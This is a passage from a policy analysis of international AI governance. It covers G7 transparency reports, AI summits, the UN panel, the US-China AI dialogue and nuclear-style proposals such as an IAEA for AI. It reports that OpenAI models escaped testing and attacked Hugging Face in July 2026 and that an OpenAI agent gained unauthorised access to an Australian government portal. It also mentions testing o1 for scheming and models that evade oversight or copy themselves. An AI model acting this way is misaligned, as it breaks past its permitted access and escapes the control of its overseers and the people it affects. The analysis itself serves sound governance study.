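How much an organisation discloses depends a good deal on its customers. Companies that sell to the public often publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies that sell to other businesses tend to put this information in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of the first 19 reports, found that disclosure about training data was inconsistent and that suppliers to businesses were among the less forthcoming. Few organisations had made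 much progress with watermarks or other technical ways to mark AI content, and organisations consulted civil society less than academia and government.

These findings are a fair guide to what the organisations chose to report, and the admitted weaknesses are probably the most reliable part, since no company gains by understating its work on watermarks. The claims about change are harder to accept. The OECD wrote of a "greater" willingness to share lessons and of "growing" investment in safety, but it had only one round of reports and no earlier answers to compare them with. Its summary also uses "many" or "several" organisations without giving numbers. The OECD (2025) relied on the developers' own accounts when it announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure.

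Not every practice that companies reported under the code can be attributed to it. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the organisations often named European Union legislation as an influence on how they manage AI. A company that must assess risks under the AI Act can describe the same assessment to the OECD with little extra work. The voluntary report makes the practice easier for outsiders to find, but the company may have adopted it because of the law.

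### Two answers to the same question

Question 1c of the first questionnaire was about how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete closely, both published their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in several paragraphs how the company tests its models. OpenAI uses both people and automated tools to attack them. Before releasing GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. The report also names outside bodies that have tested OpenAI's models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent groups, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested the o1 model for scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own.

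The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that refers readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic gave the same reference when asked how test results affect its decisions and whether it uses independent experts.

Anthropic's website may contain as much detail as OpenAI's answer, or more, so a reader cannot conclude that Anthropic tests its models less. But anyone comparing the two companies has to leave the OECD's site and find the equivalent passages, and if Anthropic later revises its website, the report will no longer show what the company said in April 2025. Both answers still satisfy the OECD's rules.

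OpenAI's longer answer is also incomplete, because it describes who did the testing but not which results would keep a model in development. Part of that information is in its answer to question 1a, about types of risk, which explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks. Those answers can be compared exactly, but they don't show how many reports the companies receive or what they have changed as a result.

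The first round of reports had the same difficulties. Bogen and her co-authors, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and held interviews. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described practices across the company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's was among the shortest, at 10 pages, and Microsoft's was the longest. Length is a poor guide to substance. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, submitted 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

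More troublingly, they observed that some of the developers under most public scrutiny, which had the means to answer fully, gave less detail than smaller organisations and referred readers to their own documents. The questionnaire was partly responsible, since many questions were about whether an organisation does something rather than how. Version 2.0 is more structured, which may help.

### The case for voluntary reports, and the doubts

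The business case for the scheme is that openness earns trust and trust brings customers. A Japanese official described this "virtuous cycle" at a meeting that Tokyo College (2026) recorded. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* and found other motives as well. Some organisations wanted to show governments they were ready for regulation, or to influence it. Others wrote for business clients choosing a supplier, and others for shareholders and the public.

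Many of the interviewees also valued preparing the report, because legal, technical and management staff had to explain to each other who was responsible for what. This benefit is plausible and does not depend on anyone reading the report. However, the 11 companies interviewed were all Japanese or American, nearly all were large, and all had already chosen to report. The other eight organisations, including Anthropic and several very small firms, were not interviewed.

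The argument that reporting helps companies win customers is weaker, because buyers can reward the more careful company only if they can tell which one it is. When Ema and her colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly. Ema's team and the OECD accept much of this objection. A ranking could penalise a company for admitting a weakness, and could lead others to stop reporting. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may also be reluctant because comparison might expose their shortcomings relative to their peers. Both concerns may be valid, but if the reports can never be compared, a company with excellent safeguards gains little more from reporting than one whose report is merely well written.

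Companies also contributed to the questions. Business at OECD says in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) that leading AI developers informed the OECD's work. Microsoft says it contributed to the task force for version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Involving companies is a sensible way to write questions that engineers can answer, but companies have little reason to press for questions that would embarrass them.

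Critics mainly doubt that the answers can be verified. Bogen and colleagues found that most were "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned, and those that described safety tests rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues still call the scheme a significant advance. They want organisations to give more figures and to disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, and they suggest that governments count good reports in a company's favour when buying AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose reports they reviewed, donate to Brookings, and one of the authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by publication. Brookings discloses both ties, which might have softened the criticism but are unlikely to explain it.

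In its April 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it tested unreleased models in monitored environments with restricted access, and that some exercises needed a controlled environment "to avoid leakage or unintended exposure". Fifteen months later, its models attacked Hugging Face. The statement may have been accurate when OpenAI made it, but even an accurate description of a safeguard would not have told readers whether the safeguard would hold. OpenAI had also written that it sometimes discloses incidents with broader impact, and it disclosed this one. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's stated practices with what happened only because the company published them.

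To find out whether the code has reduced risk, researchers would need test results or incident rates over several years, preferably with figures from companies that do not report. The second round does let researchers compare how the same 16 organisations describe themselves up to twenty months apart. But the OECD changed the questionnaire between rounds, so some differences will reflect the new form rather than changes in what the organisations do.

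## How other international efforts define the problem and relate to the G7

Two days after the G7 published its code for companies in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The main texts since then have come from a series of AI summits, the United Nations, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU), and the United States and China. They concern the same technology, and often the same few models, but they define the problem differently.

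| Effort | Stated aim | Danger named | Members | Legal form | Who checks | Words of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Seven kinds, from bias to self-copying models | G7 and EU, with 69 countries in the Friends Group | Voluntary code for companies | OECD staff check that reports are complete | "Rapidly evolving technology" |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Understand and reduce the risks of frontier AI | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration | Nobody | "Especially urgent" |
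| Seoul summit, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Help with weapons, models that evade oversight | Ten countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | Declaration, ministers' statement, company promises | Companies publish their own safety frameworks | Guarding against the risks is imperative |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Digital divides, unreliable information | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | Statement | Nobody | AI is developing rapidly |
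| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Share AI's benefits with all humanity | Chiefly unequal access | 91 countries and organisations | Voluntary declaration | Nobody | "An inflection point" |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Common evidence and a forum for every state | None singled out | All UN members, with 40 experts on the panel | General Assembly resolution | The panel assesses evidence, not conduct | A yearly report, but no deadline for action |
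| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Breaches of these | European and other states, and the EU | Treaty, binding on those that ratify | A conference of the parties, using their own reports | A legal framework is a priority |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | "Incidents", undefined | Two countries | Parallel announcements | Nobody | Next exchange by November, with no reason given |

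None of these efforts includes inspections of models or laboratories. Only the convention can legally bind states, and it also relies on governments to report on themselves.

### From catastrophic harm to impact

The British government called the Bletchley summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed it to misuse and to problems of control, which they said arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. In keeping with that diagnosis, they mostly promised research, along with testing tools, national policies that could differ, and another meeting in 2024. They called a better understanding of the risks and of possible actions "especially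 urgent".

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and discusses bias, privacy and public services before frontier models. It uses the word "catastrophic" once and does not mention extinction or nuclear weapons, although people often remember the summit as being about catastrophe.

At Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named safety, innovation and inclusion as equal aims. Their ministers met separately with a larger group and were more specific about the dangers than anyone at Bletchley had been. They described models that might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves. China attended but did not endorse either the leaders' or the ministers' statement.

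Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also made promises at Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The G7's code contains no commitment this strict. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

France named the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The participants' statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' promises, but added little about safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained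 that the text did too little on the harder questions of national security.

By the New Delhi meeting in February 2026, participants had almost stopped mentioning the dangers of AI. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they wrote that "AI’s promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Trustworthiness is one of the text's seven pillars, alongside others such as human skills, science and economic growth. Fortune (2026) judged that the week had brought plenty of investment but few binding commitments.

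Companies made voluntary commitments there as well, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). They promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. Both are useful, but less than two years earlier the companies had promised not to build certain models. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

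### Why the emphasis moved

One explanation is that the membership grew. The New Delhi Declaration's endorsers rose from 88 to 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, about three times as many as at Bletchley (The Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*). Most of the newcomers have no company near the frontier of AI, and their governments have more reason to worry about access to AI than about losing control of it. NDTV describes the declaration's voluntary form as an attempt to bridge the priorities of advanced AI economies and those of developing countries that want the basic technology.

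The number of signatories alone cannot explain why innovation and inclusion gained weight relative to safety. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm at Bletchley. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest signatories in the summit series, all of them rich countries, yet it was the first to give innovation and inclusion equal weight with safety.

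The other explanation is a change of politics, above all Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025, though the shift had started before then. Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak were still in office during the Seoul summit, and France had chosen the word "action" before Americans voted. The change of politics accounts well for the American refusal at Paris, and it fits some changes of name. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

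Washington's influence is easier to see in what it would accept. The administration that refused the Paris statement endorsed the one from New Delhi, as did China. Millennium Post's *AI for All* quotes the New Delhi participants' commitment to "foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", which hardly any government could object to. The hosts probably shaped the statements at least as much as Washington or the number of members did. Britain wanted to lead on frontier safety, France wanted investment in its AI industry, and India wanted to speak for countries that mostly buy AI from others.

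Governments continued to raise concerns about catastrophe in smaller groups after such language disappeared from broader agreements. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, which only nine states signed, covers loss of control over AI, and American and Chinese officials now discuss the same subject in private.

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year. The Assembly wanted their reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which is close to the rule for the UN's climate panel. The experts present each report at the dialogue, which is open to every member state. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first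 two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI.

On this view, governments lack common evidence, and most have no seat where others discuss the rules. A report and a seat are modest remedies, yet the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. By contrast, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, wants the UN to have the central role in a fairer system of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

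The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state may apply the same rules to private companies or choose other suitable measures for them, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention was written to address harm that institutions do to people, such as an agency refusing somebody a benefit because of a biased program, which is a very different problem from a model escaping from its developer.

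The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed it, as did the United States under President Biden. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all.

### One agreement with two names

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as one pillar of a calmer relationship, rather like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

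That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* recounts.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo expected the first session to achieve little beyond defining some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. As it turned out, the two governments did not agree even on a word for AI.

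On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The next day, China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two passages, both printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from the names. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, set up a channel for incidents, and hold the next exchange by November, or in November according to the Chinese version.

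Trump considers "artificial intelligence" a poor name and had used "super intelligence" at the UN earlier that month. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump said only that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry politely declined to adopt it, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence".

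Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than humans, the kind that people who fear extinction have in mind. The American administration uses it to mean AI in general, and Trump had recently dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. In Entman's terms, the new label makes AI's power more noticeable without defining any problem. Someone who knows only the research meaning could easily conclude that the United States and China had agreed to discuss systems far more capable than humans, when they had agreed to discuss AI in general.

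The two governments also differ on where the talks should lead, which may matter more than the name. Washington sees the bilateral channel as a substitute for global rules, while Beijing presents it as a step towards them. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo called the same dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that serves everyone, and linked it to his call for a central role for the UN.

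The United States and China assigned their AI dialogue to their trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry counts the dialogue among the results of trade consultations held from 20 to 23 September and considers the first session already over. Some news reports, however, gave November as the start.

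The arrangement helps because both men can reach their presidents quickly. But it ties AI safety to disputes over computer chips and to a trade truce that, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expires on 10 January 2027. Either side could suspend the dialogue to punish the other over something else.

### The incident channel and the nuclear hotline

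Journalists soon compared the incident channel with the nuclear hotline of 1963. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentioned that some people had likened it to a "red telephone", and ChinaTechNews put "Nuclear-Hotline-Style" in its headline. The two governments did not make this comparison in their announcements.

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American company lost control of a hacking agent and it broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick message could prevent that, much as a message about a stray missile could.

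However, a president using a nuclear hotline commands the weapons and would normally know if his own side had launched one. AI incidents usually begin inside companies. In the days before OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, an official in Washington with a direct line to Beijing may have had nothing to report. The channel can therefore work only as fast as companies detect incidents and tell their governments.

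Trust is also a problem. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway model, and the other side would have few ways to check. The channel is still useful, since silence during a real accident would be worse. But a message will calm a crisis only if the recipient has some reason to believe it, such as technical records that both sides know how to read.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Stan reports that before the September summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but Berkowitz found it unclear what would trigger an alert or what it would contain. Bessent gave a little more detail in New York, saying that each side would alert the other to serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human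 judgement in command. According to Yeni Şafak, he had earlier raised topics including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

That list overlaps considerably with what the G7's digital ministers had discussed in October. The United States had just declined to sign a statement on the subject with six allies but was ready to discuss it with its main rival, so its objection at the G7 is unlikely to have been to the subject. Kratsios's remark suggests that the administration objects to standing multilateral bodies, and a conversation between two finance officials does not create one.

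### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI, according to the same account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they announced no major breakthrough.

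The most specific result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is right, the agreement goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

But Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. The phrase "any military decisions" would cover a program that chooses which radio frequency to jam. A moment later he spoke only of "major military actions", and then of not launching a major operation without a human involved. Under the narrower wording, an army could let a drone select and kill a target by itself if a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it might mean making the decision or only being able to stop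 it.

The understanding rests on Bessent's account, and Xi's published remarks about human control concern AI in general. By contrast, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint text on nuclear risk the same day. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he spoke of moderate regulations for safety (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). At the summit, he had opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The two positions are compatible if he will accept limits he negotiates personally with Xi but not limits a wider body sets.

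The United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent praised the agreement but, in the same interview, called Chinese models dangerous and argued that America's best defence was to stay ahead. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that some people in Washington would prefer to delay any larger bargain until the American lead has grown to as much as two years, hoping that China will then accept worse terms. They may believe that AI is advancing very fast and still see no hurry to agree.

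### How the efforts connect

The OECD links more of these efforts than any other organisation. It runs the G7's reporting framework and hosts the Global Partnership on AI, and the Council of Europe's convention takes its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD's. The summits have no permanent staff, so each host starts again with its own theme. They have produced one lasting piece of work, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and for which Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The US-China dialogue shares no staff with any of these efforts.

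The membership of international AI initiatives overlaps most among rich countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. Many of the absent governments have since joined the New Delhi summit's declaration, though it requires little of them.

The texts often refer to one another vaguely. The Bletchley signatories noted the value of "common principles and codes of conduct" without mentioning the G7, which had issued both two days earlier. In New Delhi, governments promised to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" but didn't name any. The signatories of the 2026 Paris Declaration did name the Hiroshima process. Such references show that the drafters knew of one another's work, but don't settle who should do what.

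As a result, some work is duplicated. The UN's panel and the International AI Safety Report both assess the science, and a large developer may describe its safeguards both in a report to the OECD and in the framework it promised at Seoul. Repeating the scientific assessment is useful because a finding is more convincing when two groups reach it independently, but there is less reason for a company to report the same safeguards twice.

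No group is responsible for some other tasks, such as warning non-members about AI incidents. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. Australia belongs to neither the G7 nor the US-China dialogue, so neither the high-level group that France wanted nor the channel to Beijing would have required anyone to warn it.

Military AI is another gap, as it falls outside the G7's code, the UN panel's mandate and the Council of Europe's convention. Mahmood criticises the voluntary accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September for the same omission. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, but those talks do not cover the general-purpose models that armies now buy.

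### Many bodies or one

Political scientists call such a set of overlapping institutions, with none ranking above the others, a regime complex. In 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor applied the idea to climate change, arguing that a loose collection of agreements can adapt better than a single treaty when states' interests differ and nobody is sure what will work. Rules can vary with the problem, and the failure of one agreement need not stop progress under the others.

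AI governance in 2026 offers some support for this. After the G7 talks stalled, France had the Paris Declaration within days. The incident channel took about four months from the first promise of talks to an agreement in principle. It would have taken much longer at the UN, where 191 other governments would have a say. Several bodies can also try different remedies at once, which is useful while nobody knows whether company reports, treaties or hotlines reduce the danger most.

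The drawback of having several forums is that governments can choose whichever demands least, which is known as forum shopping. The American record since 2025 seems to fit this pattern, with a refusal at Paris, an endorsement at New Delhi, a refusal at the G7 and a dialogue with China on undefined terms. Smaller states, by contrast, can't afford to send experts to every meeting. And if an emergency affected thirty countries at once, no official would be responsible for alerting all of them.

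A central body could do that job. It could also pool scarce technical experts, give every country a seat, and make it harder for a government to escape a rule by taking the issue to another forum. But a universal organisation is slow to set up and slow to change. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and fragmented governance of AI and concluded that a well-designed central institution could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one might be worse. They also pointed out that terms strict enough to matter tend to keep important states out.

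This trade-off is severe at present because the United States, where the leading developers are based, explicitly rejects global governance. A central body with real powers would probably have to start without the country whose membership matters most. Several smaller agreements are therefore likely to achieve more on rules about testing and release.

Incident warnings become more useful with each additional member, and they don't require any member to give up a model or slow a company down. A small office that received reports and passed them to every affected government would need far less consent than a regulator. It would still depend on companies and their governments to report accidents that embarrass them.

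## What AI proposals take from nuclear institutions

Under nuclear agreements, inspectors visit sites, states that renounce weapons receive something in return, and suppliers restrict sales of the materials needed for a bomb. Governments have included almost none of this in their AI agreements so far, but researchers have designed AI versions of all three measures.

### The works in Hatz's review

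The 43 works that Hatz reviewed contain most of the main designs. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, reports and policy briefs that combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", and found more works in the reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations.

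These rules limit what the review can show. The sample could include a scholar who studied the IAEA closely and rejected it as a model, but probably not one who dismissed it in a short essay. Since "IAEA" was a search term, the large number of works on the agency doesn't prove that it is the most popular model. Proposals published only in Chinese are missing. The review does show which lessons scholars have drawn and where they disagree, but not whether the lessons would work for AI, because governments have tried very few of them.

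Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Works on early development study the years around the first atomic bomb to learn how people handle a technology that is about to change the world. One lesson is that an AI company should not plan to leave its safety work until the last moment and rely on a secret lead, because Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Works on international security, which deal with rivalry between states, tend to avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general technology rather than a weapon. One of them studies American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, and finds that sharing complex techniques required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing secrets.

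Works on international institutions propose agencies and treaties, often with the IAEA or the NPT in mind. Works on domestic regulation look at nuclear power stations, whose operators must convince a regulator that the plant is safe, report incidents and carry insurance against accidents. Hatz finds the domestic literature quite optimistic. This may be because a government can copy a rule from its own nuclear regulator without asking a rival to do the same.

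Scholars have also changed which nuclear precedents they study as AI has developed. Earlier works often examined the 1940s, when the bomb was new or did not yet exist, while recent ones look more at the IAEA, the NPT and later treaties. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may shift faster than researchers can publish.

Authors sometimes choose nuclear precedents because readers already know them, and not only because they fit AI well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says it relies mainly on nuclear arms control partly because the risks are of comparable size, and partly because people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. This makes the comparison efficient, whereas adding chemical weapons treaties or telecommunications standards would fragment the argument. The appeal to shared intuitions would hold even if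 chemical weapons were the closer match.

### Inspectors: an IAEA for AI

Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI called in spring 2023 for an agency like the IAEA "for superintelligence efforts". IAEA safeguards begin with a country declaring what nuclear material it holds and describing the design of each facility. A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the NPT does this under an agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It must also send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

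The next step is accounting, in which the operator keeps a ledger of the material that arrives, leaves and remains, and agency staff compare it with the state's reports and their own measurements. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the figures rarely match exactly, so someone could remove small amounts over time and pass the loss off as measurement error.

Inspectors then check the material itself. They count items, take samples, examine seals and review camera recordings. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists the tricks they have to look for, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

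To decide how much inspection effort a site needs, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched material. These amounts are larger than the minimum needed for an explosion because they allow for losses in manufacture.

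The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days, material in spent reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Inspectors have to detect a diversion quickly enough for other governments to respond, so material that can be converted faster needs more frequent checks.

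If a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can, as a last step, report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its assistance.

This system took decades to build. Until the 1990s, inspectors focused on the material that states had declared. After the agency found undeclared material and activities in some countries, it began work in 1993 on ways to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. That work led to a 1997 model agreement under which states report more and give inspectors access to more places.

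In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) gives one of the more detailed proposals for adapting nuclear institutions to AI, starting with national rules. A company would notify its government before a very large training run. Later it would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do, and a regulator might eventually be able to refuse permission. The company would also have its models independently tested before release.

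Chip inventories would play the role of the nuclear ledger. Owners of the largest data centres would report how heavily they use their chips. An auditor could check these reports by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Inspectors could also visit to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips or moved them.

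An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes, starting with joint evaluations of models and only later trying inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as guard against it. He suggests replacing referral to the Security Council with a separate agreement on chips, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. This would probably penalise a country faster than a Security Council vote could, if the countries making the chips stayed united.

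Any such agency would have difficulty deciding what counts as diversion. Nuclear inspectors look for material that has left peaceful use, but the same AI model can help a hospital repair its software and help an intruder break into it, without moving or changing. By counting chips and training runs, the agency could estimate how big a model is likely to be, but not what people will do with it. For that it would need to test the models themselves, and testers were still working out their methods when Belfield wrote.

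Safeguards that check chips and declared runs are meant to catch hidden projects, but the worst incidents of 2026 came from companies that were already known. OpenAI, for example, was testing a model it had developed fairly openly when its models escaped in July 2026. An inspector who had confirmed every chip and every declared run on its premises would have found nothing wrong, and the attack on Hugging Face would still have gone ahead.

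Inspectors would also have less warning time with AI. The IAEA can plan inspections around the days or months that a state needs to make bomb parts, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model almost at once. Belfield proposes better security as the remedy and refers to five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but no company had reached that level when he wrote.

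The most serious mismatch is in who gets inspected. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not accept full safeguards. Each offers a list of facilities, and the IAEA selects from it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) observes that IAEA monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the great powers, because the leading developers are there.

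New START is a partial exception. Each side accepted inspections because it gained the same access in return. A treaty of that kind seems a better model than the IAEA for checks between the United States and China. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a cyber weapon depends on secrecy, so showing it to a rival may ruin it, whereas an inspector can count stored explosives without making them less useful.

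Most of the scholars in Hatz's review who discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and many think copying any single institution would be a mistake. Some add that governments do not agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima. Belfield built on President Biden's executive order requiring American companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

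### The bargain: restraint in return for benefits

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear power and a promise of disarmament by the treaty's nuclear-armed members. Two proposals from 2024 apply parts of this exchange to AI.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the UN. Members of the proposed scheme would commit to regulating the most capable AI at home under common safety standards, sharing the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keeping advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing from states that do not join.

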